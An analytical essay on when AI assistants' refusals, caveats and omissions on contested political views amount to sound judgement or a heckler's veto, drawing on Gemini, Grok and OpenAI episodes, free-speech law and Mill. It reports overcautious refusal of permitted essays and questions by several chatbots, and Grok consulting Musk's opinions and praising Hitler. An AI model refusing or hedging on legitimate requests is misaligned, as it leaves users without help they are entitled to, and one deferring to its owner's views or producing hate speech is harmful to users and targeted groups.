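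Reliance on vocabulary could explain why some models hedge more when they argue against immigration or gender policies. Racist and anti-transgender abuse is an obvious subject for safety training, and a lawful essay arguing for lower immigration shares more vocabulary with abuse of immigrants than an essay arguing for higher immigration does. A model that relied on vocabulary would therefore treat the two sides differently even if its developers had no political aim. XSTest does not include requests for political essays, so this explanation remains a plausible inference. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model, one with examples of hate speech and one without, then giving both the same paired prompts.

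In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. The company says it treats behavior that contradicts its rules as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing the behavior or the rules.

### Reputation as a written goal

OpenAI has been unusually open about wanting to protect itself. Its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The February 2025 *Model Spec* replaced this with the goal of maintaining the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI kept that wording in October 2025, alongside the goals of empowering users and preventing serious harm.

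In March 2026, OpenAI shortened the goal to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate" in its article about the Spec. The change may mean little, because the article was summarizing the Spec and, in business jargon, a license to operate already includes public acceptance.

Whether the phrase about reputational harm remains in the October 29, 2026 version is unconfirmed. None of the five values that OpenAI announced with that version concerns the company's reputation. But the earlier goal appeared in the introduction, not among the instructions to the model, so the new list of values doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped it. Mowshowitz noticed that the explanation of what the highest-ranking rules are for now emphasizes violations of "applicable laws" more and physical harm less.

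The goal of avoiding reputational harm could still affect how the model treats an unpopular opinion. OpenAI writes that the Spec's introduction is not a direct instruction but should help resolve ambiguity in how the Spec applies. Requests for contentious essays are often ambiguous. If a rule could support either a direct essay or a heavily qualified one, this goal favors the one that will draw fewer complaints.

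However, OpenAI's examples don't always favor the cautious answer. OpenAI says the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, and that dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically is a violation. It also lists legal and communications staff among the many people who comment on the Spec. People who worry about bad publicity therefore have a way to influence the rules, but this doesn't show that they have softened any particular opinion.

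In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI also commits to being transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behavior in its own products, for instance because of local laws, especially if fundamental human rights are at stake. If OpenAI made such a change to satisfy a government and didn't explain it, it would break that commitment. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models don't have to make the same commitment.

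### Asking the public

OpenAI has also tried to find out which behavior people want. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings matched about 80% of the time.

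Some of that agreement may not come from the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. It may have been predicting what people like when it was supposed to be applying the rules. The rules are also loose. OpenAI's example is the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which protects users who want an unpopular essay but could reasonably lead to different rankings.

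The participants all read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants also judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as one person using the same permission to mass-produce targeted propaganda. Staff considered those risks when deciding which proposals to adopt, and rejected or postponed some proposals. Possible manipulation is a reason based on harm, but staff also considered practical constraints and product changes already under way, so a rejection isn't evidence of a single motive.

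In its work on public input, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, so its method was designed to find what most of them wanted. If most people prefer an assistant to soften an opinion they dislike, adopting that preference would make the assistant more popular but treat the opinion's supporters worse. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among participants matters and says it wants to study it in the future.

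### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it added racial diversity to pictures where that made no sense. When they asked for German soldiers in 1943, it drew some who were black or Asian. Others complained that it declined to draw white people. Conservative commentators and Elon Musk led the criticism on X, but the pictures of Nazi soldiers offended people across the political spectrum.

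Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had not accounted for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated some harmless requests as sensitive. The feature returned that August, at first for paying users.

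Raghavan's main stated reason for the pause was accuracy. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave more weight to the reaction in a memo to staff, writing that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". The speed of the pause suggests that the outcry determined its timing. But the critics had pointed out a real error that Google might not have noticed without them. A company that changes its product after complaints may be correcting a mistake, placating critics, or both.

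This episode concerned pictures rather than political essays, but it is useful evidence because a company admitted both that a deliberate policy went wrong and that caution spread further than anyone intended. An outsider looking at one strange picture or refusal could not have told the two apart.

### Gemini and elections

Google announced in December 2023 that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered, "out of an abundance of caution". It used the same phrase when it extended the limits to India in March 2024, before the general election there. The chatbot, Gemini, directed users who asked about parties or candidates to Google Search.

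A few weeks before that extension, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for technology, said that an answer from Gemini violated Indian law. A user had asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. It gave a more evasive answer about Donald Trump. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics.

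Google's December announcement shows that it had planned the policy before Gemini gave the answer about Modi, which is evidence against the minister's complaint being the reason for the restriction. The complaint may still have affected how quickly or strictly Google applied the policy in India, but the public record doesn't show that.

Google's phrase "abundance of caution" doesn't specify the danger. Telling voters the wrong polling date would do harm, and chatbots made mistakes of that kind in 2024. But a company worried only about such mistakes could have blocked questions about voting procedures and still explained the candidates' policies. A broad restriction also protects Google from accusations of favoring a candidate. In March 2025, four months after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions and sometimes would not name the president.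 By then the risk of misleading voters was a much weaker explanation, although Google may have left an old filter in place.

### Grok and political incorrectness

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called this "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. Early the next month, xAI added the previously described instruction about politically incorrect claims.

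Grok's posts praising Hitler followed on July 8, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called them dangerous. The next day, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked over insults to President Erdoğan and others. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Its stated reason concerned harm, but the company was also facing intense publicity.

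xAI's apology on July 12 gave a different technical explanation. It blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The second instruction could have made Grok imitate extremists who wrote to it. According to xAI, the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

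The sequence therefore doesn't show that allowing an assistant to make politically incorrect claims is enough to make it praise Hitler. Outsiders can't rerun those 16 hours with one instruction removed at a time, so they can't independently check how much each instruction contributed.

### What outsiders cannot establish

Suppose an assistant adds four caveats to an essay arguing for lower immigration and one to an essay arguing for higher immigration. Researchers can show that the difference is consistent, but any of the causes described here could produce it. They can learn more from an open-weight model by comparing the pretrained version with the finished one and by removing the system prompt. With a commercial assistant, they usually have to rely on the timing of changes and the company's explanations.

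The companies could publish records that would narrow the possibilities.

| Possible cause | What a company could disclose |
|---|---|
| Training text | How often each side's case appears, and how the pretrained model writes both essays |
| Raters' preferences | Instructions to raters, and the reward model's scores for matched essays |
| Safety training | Examples of political requests that the company taught the model to refuse |
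| Deliberate policy | Dated changes to rules, filters and system prompts, with the reasons staff gave at the time |

Reward-model scores would be especially useful. A company could run a few hundred matched essays through its reward model and publish the score differences without releasing the model. If one side's essays scored the same whether direct or qualified, but the other side's scored lower when direct, training would be encouraging the assistant to hedge more on the second side. The scores would not show why, so it would also be useful to see the instructions given to raters.

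Messages staff sent before a change would be the best evidence of why a company made it, because they could show whether staff discussed accuracy and harm or only who would complain. Published rules are less informative, because OpenAI says its Spec does not fully describe its training or every internal policy distinction. Staff may also write "safety" in a record when they are mainly worried about the press.

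Even a published system prompt can leave out an important influence on an assistant's answers. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's opinions before answering, which Willison could tell only because it displayed its searches. He found no instruction in its system prompt to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that, as an AI built by xAI, it should look for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to discourage this.

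## When is avoiding a view sound judgement, and when is it suppression?

An assistant that avoids a view is using sound judgment when its reason would hold even if nobody complained, such as poor evidence or a risk that the text could get someone hurt. If it avoids the view because it expects complaints, it is suppressing the view. This distinction comes from court cases about crowds and police, and some parts of those cases have no obvious counterpart in a conversation with an assistant.

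### Who is the speaker?

Irving Feiner was plainly the speaker when he stood on a soapbox in Syracuse, but in a conversation with an AI assistant, the speaker could be the user, the business that built the product, or the people who hold the disfavored view.

The user's claim is strongest when the request already contains an opinion. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* compares AI to the printing press and argues that a prompt, or even a casual question, "reflects a user's intent and expressive choice". That is true of someone who asks for a speech against a new tax, but it is a stretch for someone who asks whether fluoridated water is safe, because that person wants information and has expressed almost nothing. This second user is closer to a listener and would complain that the assistant withheld something.

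A business that builds on another company's model can be a speaker too. In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI let such a developer instruct the model to argue against affirmative action. If OpenAI had blocked that instruction for fear of protests, it would have silenced the developer. But a developer can also use instructions to restrict its own users, as an employer would if it told its staff's AI assistant never to mention unions.

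When an assistant leaves out a view's arguments, the users who never hear them have the best grounds for complaint. The people who hold the view usually aren't speakers in the conversation. A campaigner against fluoridation, for example, has no more right to a paragraph in an assistant's answer to a stranger than to a column in a newspaper, though the campaign may still suffer from the omission.

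### Who is the heckler?

Because the user wants the text, the heckler has to be an outsider, who will usually never see it. Under the Illinois court's ruling on Skokie, residents who disliked swastikas would have had to stay away from a march, but someone who would dislike an essay in a stranger's chat window has nothing to avoid. Objectors have a better case once the user posts the essay, but they can then reply to it, and the website can apply its own rules.

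The hecklers in the court cases often threatened violence, whereas most people who object to a chatbot's answers threaten only its maker's reputation or sales. A company that gives in to bad publicity therefore has a weaker excuse than the police in Syracuse, who could at least argue that somebody might get hurt. Governments are an exception, because they can fine the company or imprison the user.

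Unlike a police officer, an AI company has no public duty to protect anyone and can't arrest a heckler. It comes closest to protecting the speaker first when it announces that its assistant writes for all sides and then accepts the criticism. OpenAI took this approach to criticism of itself in 2025. Its model should write a critique of the company for not open-sourcing all its models if a user asks for one, and refusing because OpenAI made the model counts as a violation.

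### Can the user go elsewhere?

Feiner received a thirty-day sentence, whereas a user whose assistant declines an essay can write it unaided or try another assistant. That user may lose only an hour's work, though the loss is greater for someone who writes with difficulty or in a second language. American courts give little weight to the government's argument that people can speak elsewhere. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), a case about leaflets, the Supreme Court refused to excuse a restriction on the ground that people could speak "in some other place". A private company can make this argument more fairly, because it controls only its own product.

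The reply works only if companies make different choices. If there were four assistants and each company independently declined a fifth of contentious essays, all four would decline the same essay 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. But the companies hear from the same journalists, campaigners and regulators, and if their choices matched perfectly, the figure would be 20%. In the January 2024 test, all five chatbots declined to write the post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport, so switching among them would not have helped a user.

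Refusals have since become rarer and models differ more, so the reply that users can try another assistant is more persuasive when one openly declines a request. But someone whose answer left out an argument has no reason to look for another assistant.

### Hearing opponents at their strongest

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the usual starting point for the case against avoiding a view. Its argument applies better to private companies than the First Amendment does, because Mill worried about public opinion as much as about the law. He thought the law restricted people less in England than in most of Europe, and that public opinion perhaps restricted them more. Social pressure carries milder penalties than a prison sentence, but he considered it harder to escape.

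Mill gave four reasons for hearing an unpopular opinion. It may be true. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice. They may also stop understanding what it means, until it becomes "a mere formal profession" (quoted in *Academic Freedom Introduction*, 2018).

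He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not from teachers who supply a refutation at the same time. Pi's answer about women's sport was mostly rebuttal, the kind of presentation he warned against. An assistant that writes for every side can't defend each one in earnest, but it can state each side's case at full strength and direct the user to authors who believe it.

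Mill considered the objection that people have to act on their best judgment even though they might be wrong, as governments do when they levy taxes. He replied that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it true to prevent anyone from refuting it. On this reasoning, an assistant may state plainly that vaccines don't cause autism, but it shouldn't hide the studies that critics cite.

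Mill accepted some limits on speech. He thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He was also writing mainly about silencing people, and a company that declines to write an essay leaves the user free to publish one. His case is therefore stronger against omissions, which keep an argument from the reader, than against a refusal that only takes up some of the user's time.

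Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt make the case in more legal terms. Under human rights standards, a restriction on speech must have a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, and be proportionate to it. For their 2024 test, they requested "soft" hate speech, which they define as controversial statements that may cause pain to members of a group but are not intended to harm and do not amount to incitement under international law. They found that none of the companies defined precisely whom its hate speech rules protected, and that the rules seemed even stricter than those of social media.

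They compared the rules with the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed guide that includes a six-part test for incitement. One part is how widely the speech spreads, which they think is probably less worrying for a chatbot than for social media. A chatbot's text has one reader until somebody publishes it. But a chatbot can also produce a thousand versions for someone who intends to publish them all, so this reasoning applies better to a student's essay than to a propaganda campaign.

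### Experts as gatekeepers

The best-developed defenses of exclusion concern *no-platforming*, the practice of stopping someone from speaking, often at a university, because of their views. In *No Platforming*, the philosophers Simpson and Srinivasan (2018) defend some of it without relying on the claim that the speech does harm. They think arguments from harm mostly persuade people who already want the speaker excluded. Such arguments are also hard to limit. If the feminist writer Germaine Greer shares the blame for violence against transgender women because of her views on gender, an economist who opposes welfare programs might share the blame for poverty, and each side could use the argument to exclude the other.

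Simpson and Srinivasan start instead from everyday academic decisions that depend partly on content, such as what lecturers teach and which papers journals reject. Following the legal scholar Robert Post, they argue that academic freedom protects such decisions if qualified experts make them to advance knowledge rather than another agenda. A university can turn away a Holocaust denier for ignoring the standards of historical research, whatever the audience would think. Left-wing students can't properly exclude the economist if other economists consider her competent.

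Greer is one of Simpson and Srinivasan's hard cases. In 2015 more than 3,000 people signed a petition asking Cardiff University to withdraw her invitation to lecture. Scholars in the relevant fields disagree about whether her views on transgender women are still open to debate, so the university had no agreed standard to apply. Simpson and Srinivasan also suggest, more tentatively, that students can sometimes help set a discipline's standards. Here their position comes closest to a heckler's veto, because the people who judge a speaker's competence would include those campaigning to exclude her.

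In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, the mathematician Sokal (2026) replies that experts should judge a speaker's methods, not the conclusions. He approvingly quotes Humphrey Allen's view that whether a claim deserves a platform depends on how well it is argued, not on whether it is true. Otherwise scholars could never overturn a widely accepted mistake. Sokal would read "expertise" broadly when it protects a dissenter and narrowly when someone uses it to exclude one, because he thinks appeals to settled science can disguise ideological suppression.

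Only part of this debate applies to assistants. When an assistant follows historians on the Holocaust, it relies on people qualified to judge. But a company's communications staff are not qualified to decide whether the dispute over women's sport is closed, and they are the kind of outsiders Post wanted to keep away from academic decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges a related danger, that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed instructions according to the company's own idea of what is good for society. Assistants also don't face a university's limit on lecture slots, since writing an essay for one view doesn't prevent them from writing another for the opposite view.

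The losing side of a settled question can still be worth hearing, as when a history class reads arguments for slavery. *Not Up for Debate* argues that the pursuit of knowledge can give reasons to exclude a view even when the issue is unsettled, and reasons not to exclude one even when the issue is settled.

### Credibility and dignity

Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, argues that giving someone a platform creates evidence. Suppose two friends, equally good at arithmetic, split a restaurant bill evenly, and one calculates £34 each while the other calculates £36. Both should become less confident, even though neither has found a mistake. Levy calls this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone formed a belief. An invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence, because it indicates that the speaker is competent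 and worth hearing. Even if a later speaker refutes the claims, the invitation still counts as evidence.

If Levy is right, a bad argument gains credibility when an assistant chooses to include it, and a caveat does not entirely remove that credibility. But he exempts people who select themselves, such as someone who climbs onto a soapbox or uploads their own film to YouTube. Netflix and Amazon gave a little credibility to *Root Cause*, a documentary claiming that root canals cause cancer, because they choose what to carry. When a user asks for an essay arguing for a view, the user has selected the view, so writing the essay lends it little credibility. An assistant that volunteers the view in answer to an open question lends it more, because the assistant, like Netflix, chose what to include.

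Levy's argument covers only views that we have good reason to think wrong, so it is little use in disputes about values. In replies to readers, he also acknowledged that an excluded speaker can present the exclusion as a sign of suppressed truth. But creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say the debates took place. Levy thinks it is partly an empirical question which effect is larger, and the answer may vary by issue. An assistant's refusal could make a view seem either disreputable or forbidden.

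The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a different reason for restraint in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He defends hate speech laws because they protect dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an ordinary member of society. He argues that posters depicting a minority as vermin undermine its members' assurance that they can go about their lives as equals, and show other bigots that they are not alone. He distinguishes this harm to dignity from offense, which he doesn't think the law should prevent, and from criticism of a group's beliefs.

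A company that declines to write such a poster for Waldron's reason isn't giving in to a heckler, because the damage occurs whether or not anyone complains. Waldron is concerned with what people see around them, so his argument applies more to a poster than to an essay that one person reads. People can also abuse his argument by describing mere offense as an injury to dignity.

### Four checks

Courts have not developed a test for whether an assistant's answer amounts to a heckler's veto. But the law on hostile audiences, and the disputes around it, suggest four questions to ask about a refusal, a caveat or an omission:

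- **Would the response stand if nobody objected?** Forsyth County lost because its permit fee could rise with the hostility that officials expected.
- **Would the mirror-image request get the same treatment?** This adapts the rule against viewpoint discrimination. OpenAI used a similar idea in its 2025 rules on fairness, under which identical mathematical proofs should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.
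- **Would a milder response do?** The police should try to protect a speaker before silencing one, and human rights law requires restrictions to be proportionate.
- **Does the assistant tell the user what it has withheld?** Forsyth County's administrator never had to explain a fee. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a model that may use only metric units gets a question about miles. It should answer in kilometers and mention that it can't use miles.

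The no-objection check is the closest to the legal idea. It involves a hypothetical, but nobody has to discover the company's motive to apply it. Justice Black judged the officers in Syracuse by what they had tried rather than by their sincerity, and an outsider can similarly ask whether evidence or harm would justify a refusal if nobody had complained.

The mirror-image check is easier to run, but the two requests it compares may not be equivalent. They differ in important ways in four of these five cases.

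| Request | Mirror image | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| An essay against transgender women competing in women's sport | An essay in favor | Little, since both sides rely on incomplete research and disputed values |
| An essay claiming that vaccines cause autism | An essay claiming that they don't | Evidence, and the risk to unvaccinated children |
| An essay denying the Holocaust | An essay documenting it | Evidence, and the use of denial to attack Jews |
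| A pamphlet against Thailand's king | A pamphlet praising the king | The risk of prison for critics |
| A defense of slavery for a history class | An abolitionist speech for the same class | The moral merits, though both teach the same history |

### The sports essays

An assistant would have little reason to decline the essay against transgender women's participation if nobody objected to it. People disagree partly about how much physical advantage remains after hormone treatment, which may vary by sport, and partly about how to weigh fairness against inclusion. In 2023 World Athletics, which governs track and field, barred transgender women who had gone through male puberty from international women's events. An assistant can't reasonably treat a position as too weak or extreme to argue when a major sports federation has adopted it.

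The two essays should therefore get the same treatment. In 2024, Claude 2 declined both, which passes the mirror-image check but fails the milder-response check, since it could have written two civil essays. Waldron's argument might justify leaving out a passage that calls transgender women frauds or predators, but not one about race times or muscle mass. If the assistant leaves out something abusive that the user asked for, a short sentence is enough to disclose the omission.

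Adding the same caveat to both essays would be harmless but probably pointless, because the user knows the other side exists. Adding a caveat to only one would require a reason that applies only to that side.

### Vaccines and autism

By contrast, an assistant could decline to write a persuasive leaflet telling parents that vaccines cause autism even if nobody would complain, because the claim has failed repeated tests and parents who believe it may leave a child unprotected against measles. Sokal's emphasis on methods leads to the same result, because the assistant would have to misrepresent the research or leave most of it out to make the leaflet convincing.

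The same assistant would presumably write a leaflet saying that vaccines don't cause autism, so it would fail a crude version of the mirror-image check. A fairer version would compare requests with similarly weak evidence and similar risk but different supporters. For example, the second request could be for a leaflet claiming that an unproven herbal remedy can replace insulin. If the assistant wrote that leaflet but refused to write one claiming that vaccines cause autism, evidence and harm would not explain the difference.

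Refusing to write the leaflet doesn't justify refusing to discuss the subject. A user may be preparing to talk with a worried relative, and the assistant can set out the case as believers make it, attribute it to them, and explain what later studies found. It can also write a forceful essay against compulsory vaccination, which raises a real dispute about parents' rights. Offering that essay instead of the leaflet is milder than a flat refusal, provided the assistant says it isn't what the user requested.

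Levy's argument also applies most clearly to this kind of claim. If an assistant raised the supposed link in a general answer about childhood vaccines, even to reject it, some readers might think the question was open. That is a reason to leave the claim out until a user asks about it.

### Holocaust denial

Holocaust denial is one of Simpson and Srinivasan's easy cases, because no academic discipline treats whether the Holocaust happened as an open question. The deniers' methods are also poor. The writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a denier, and in 2000 an English judge found that he had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence.

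A company has a good reason to stop its assistant from writing persuasive Holocaust denial, and also a self-interested one, since almost everyone would object. Nobody outside the company could tell which reason was decisive. But the refusal clearly passes the no-objection check, because the evidence and the use of denial to stir up hatred of Jews would justify it even if the public were indifferent. The refusal can therefore be right even if the company also wants to avoid a scandal.

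For most purposes, an assistant can describe Holocaust deniers' claims and show where they fail instead of refusing to discuss them. Teachers and content moderators, for example, need to know what deniers claim. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. If a company applies German law to a request, it should tell the user, because otherwise an American might mistake a local legal rule for a judgment about the subject.

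An assistant can also refuse too much. Historians have replaced the old Soviet figure of four million deaths at Auschwitz with an estimate of about 1.1 million, and they have long argued over when the Nazi leadership decided on genocide. An assistant that treated every revised figure as denial would suppress the scholarship that refutes the deniers.

### A pamphlet against Thailand's king

Many models have declined requests of this kind. If nobody objected to criticism of the king, it would carry no prison sentence, and the main reason for refusing would disappear. A refusal meant to protect the user therefore fails the no-objection check, even though the danger is real and the motive may be kind. The police who led Feiner off his soapbox might also have said they were protecting him.

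A pamphlet praising the king is much safer to distribute than one criticizing him, because the government punishes the critical pamphlet's author for the opinion. The risk in the vaccine case is different, since the leaflet about autism endangers children if readers believe it, whether or not anyone dislikes it. If an assistant counted both risks in the same way, any government could make criticism of itself harder to obtain by increasing the penalty.

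It matters who bears the risk. A user can choose to risk arrest, but a friend in Bangkok named in the pamphlet has not made that choice. An assistant could explain the law, suggest leaving out identifying details, and then write the pamphlet. It could also decline to invent accusations of crime, as it should when writing about any public figure.

OpenAI's new Spec supports warning the user without taking over the decision. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. In its example of an angry email, the model can say the user might regret it but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. The same principle applies to a pamphlet that could lead to prison, though the warning should be more forceful.

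The company may have its own reason to refuse if it has staff in Thailand who could face prosecution. That risk to third parties deserves more weight than bad publicity. But it still results from a government's hostility, so the company should try narrower measures, such as restricting the service inside Thailand, before it refuses a user in Australia. If it does refuse, it should tell the user which law is the reason. The worst response would be to write a bland pamphlet about the monarchy. OpenAI classed a similar evasion as a violation in 2025. In its example, a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square and gets a travel guide's description of the place.

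### A defense of slavery in a history class

Suppose a teacher asks for a speech that a southern senator might have given in 1837, the year John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". If no one objected, an assistant would have no good reason to decline. Students can't follow the abolitionists' replies without knowing the arguments they were answering. Simpson and Srinivasan think philosophers today would rightly dismiss a colleague who defended slavery, but that judgment is about someone arguing for slavery now, which the teacher isn't doing.

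The assistant should write this speech and an abolitionist one equally well, though it needn't treat the two positions as morally equal. OpenAI separated these duties in its 2025 rules, which required a model to call slavery wrong when asked directly, but to comply with requests for role-play or creative help without imposing an objective point of view. Interrupting the senator every few lines to condemn him would make the lesson worse and insult a teacher who presumably agrees with the assistant.

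Waldron's concern has some force here because a class is a public setting, and black students may have to listen to the speech. The teacher can judge better than the assistant whether someone should read it aloud. A date and a sentence of context at the top would make the text harder to pass off as a modern manifesto. The assistant could also suggest Calhoun's own speech, which would satisfy Mill's wish to hear a view from someone who believes it.

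Someone could pretend to be a teacher to get propaganda. But the old speeches are freely available, so a refusal would prevent little and would inconvenience real teachers. If the user asked the assistant to adapt the text into a post urging the enslavement of black people today, the purpose and likely harm would be different, as in Mill's example of a speech to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

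### When the checks disagree

A deliberately weakened essay is milder than a refusal, but the user may mistake it for the best case the view's supporters can make. The milder-response check therefore depends on disclosure. If an assistant won't say that it has weakened an essay, it would do better to decline openly and let the user look elsewhere.

However, disclosing a bad reason for refusing doesn't justify the refusal. If an assistant said frankly that it wouldn't write an essay because the essay would attract complaints, the user would know what had happened and could switch to another assistant, but the refusal would still be a heckler's veto.

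The mirror-image check is the hardest to apply, because anyone who wants to keep a one-sided refusal can argue that the evidence or the risk differs between the two sides. Sometimes it does, as with vaccines and autism. But people who dislike an opinion usually call it false or dangerous, and they may sincerely believe it. Three of the chatbots in the 2024 test would argue only one side on the origin of Covid-19, although the question was unresolved.

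Anyone who relies on such a difference should therefore be able to state it in a way others can test. For example, "Parents who believe this may refuse the measles vaccine" identifies who could get hurt and how, so a critic can dispute it, whereas "This content could be harmful" would fit almost any contested essay. The assistant's response should also go no further than the difference warrants. Weak evidence may justify a correction or declining to write propaganda, but not refusing to describe what the other side believes.
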